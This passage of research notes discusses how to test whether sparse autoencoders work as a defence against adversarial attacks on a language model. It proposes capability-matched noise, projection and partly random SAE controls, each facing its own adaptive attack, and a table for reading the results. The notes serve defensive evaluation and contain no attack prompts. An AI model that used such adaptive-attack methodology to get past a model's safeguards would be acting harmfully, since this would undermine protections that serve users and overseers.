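Good scores on loss and KL divergence are weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly random SAEs did only modestly worse on these measures than fully trained ones. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting point came close to the fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them.

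Gurnee's result implies that random noise of the same size as the SAE's reconstruction error would harm the model less than the SAE does, so the SAE might look more protective just because it does more damage. Each control should therefore have a second version, matched to the SAE on the model's remaining capability rather than on reconstruction error. The noise should stay fixed during the attack, since fresh noise at every step would hinder the attacker's search. Each version needs its own adaptive attack.

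| Result at equal capability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Noise lowers ASR as much as the SAE | General damage |
| The projection does as well as the SAE, but noise does not | Fewer directions for the attacker to use |
| Only the partly random SAE does as well | Sparsity, whatever the features represent |
| The SAE does better than all three | Something in the features it learned |

The capability measure should include tasks that require the model to write text and follow instructions. If researchers matched these defences on MMLU alone, they could treat a model that writes fluently and one that writes gibberish as equally capable.
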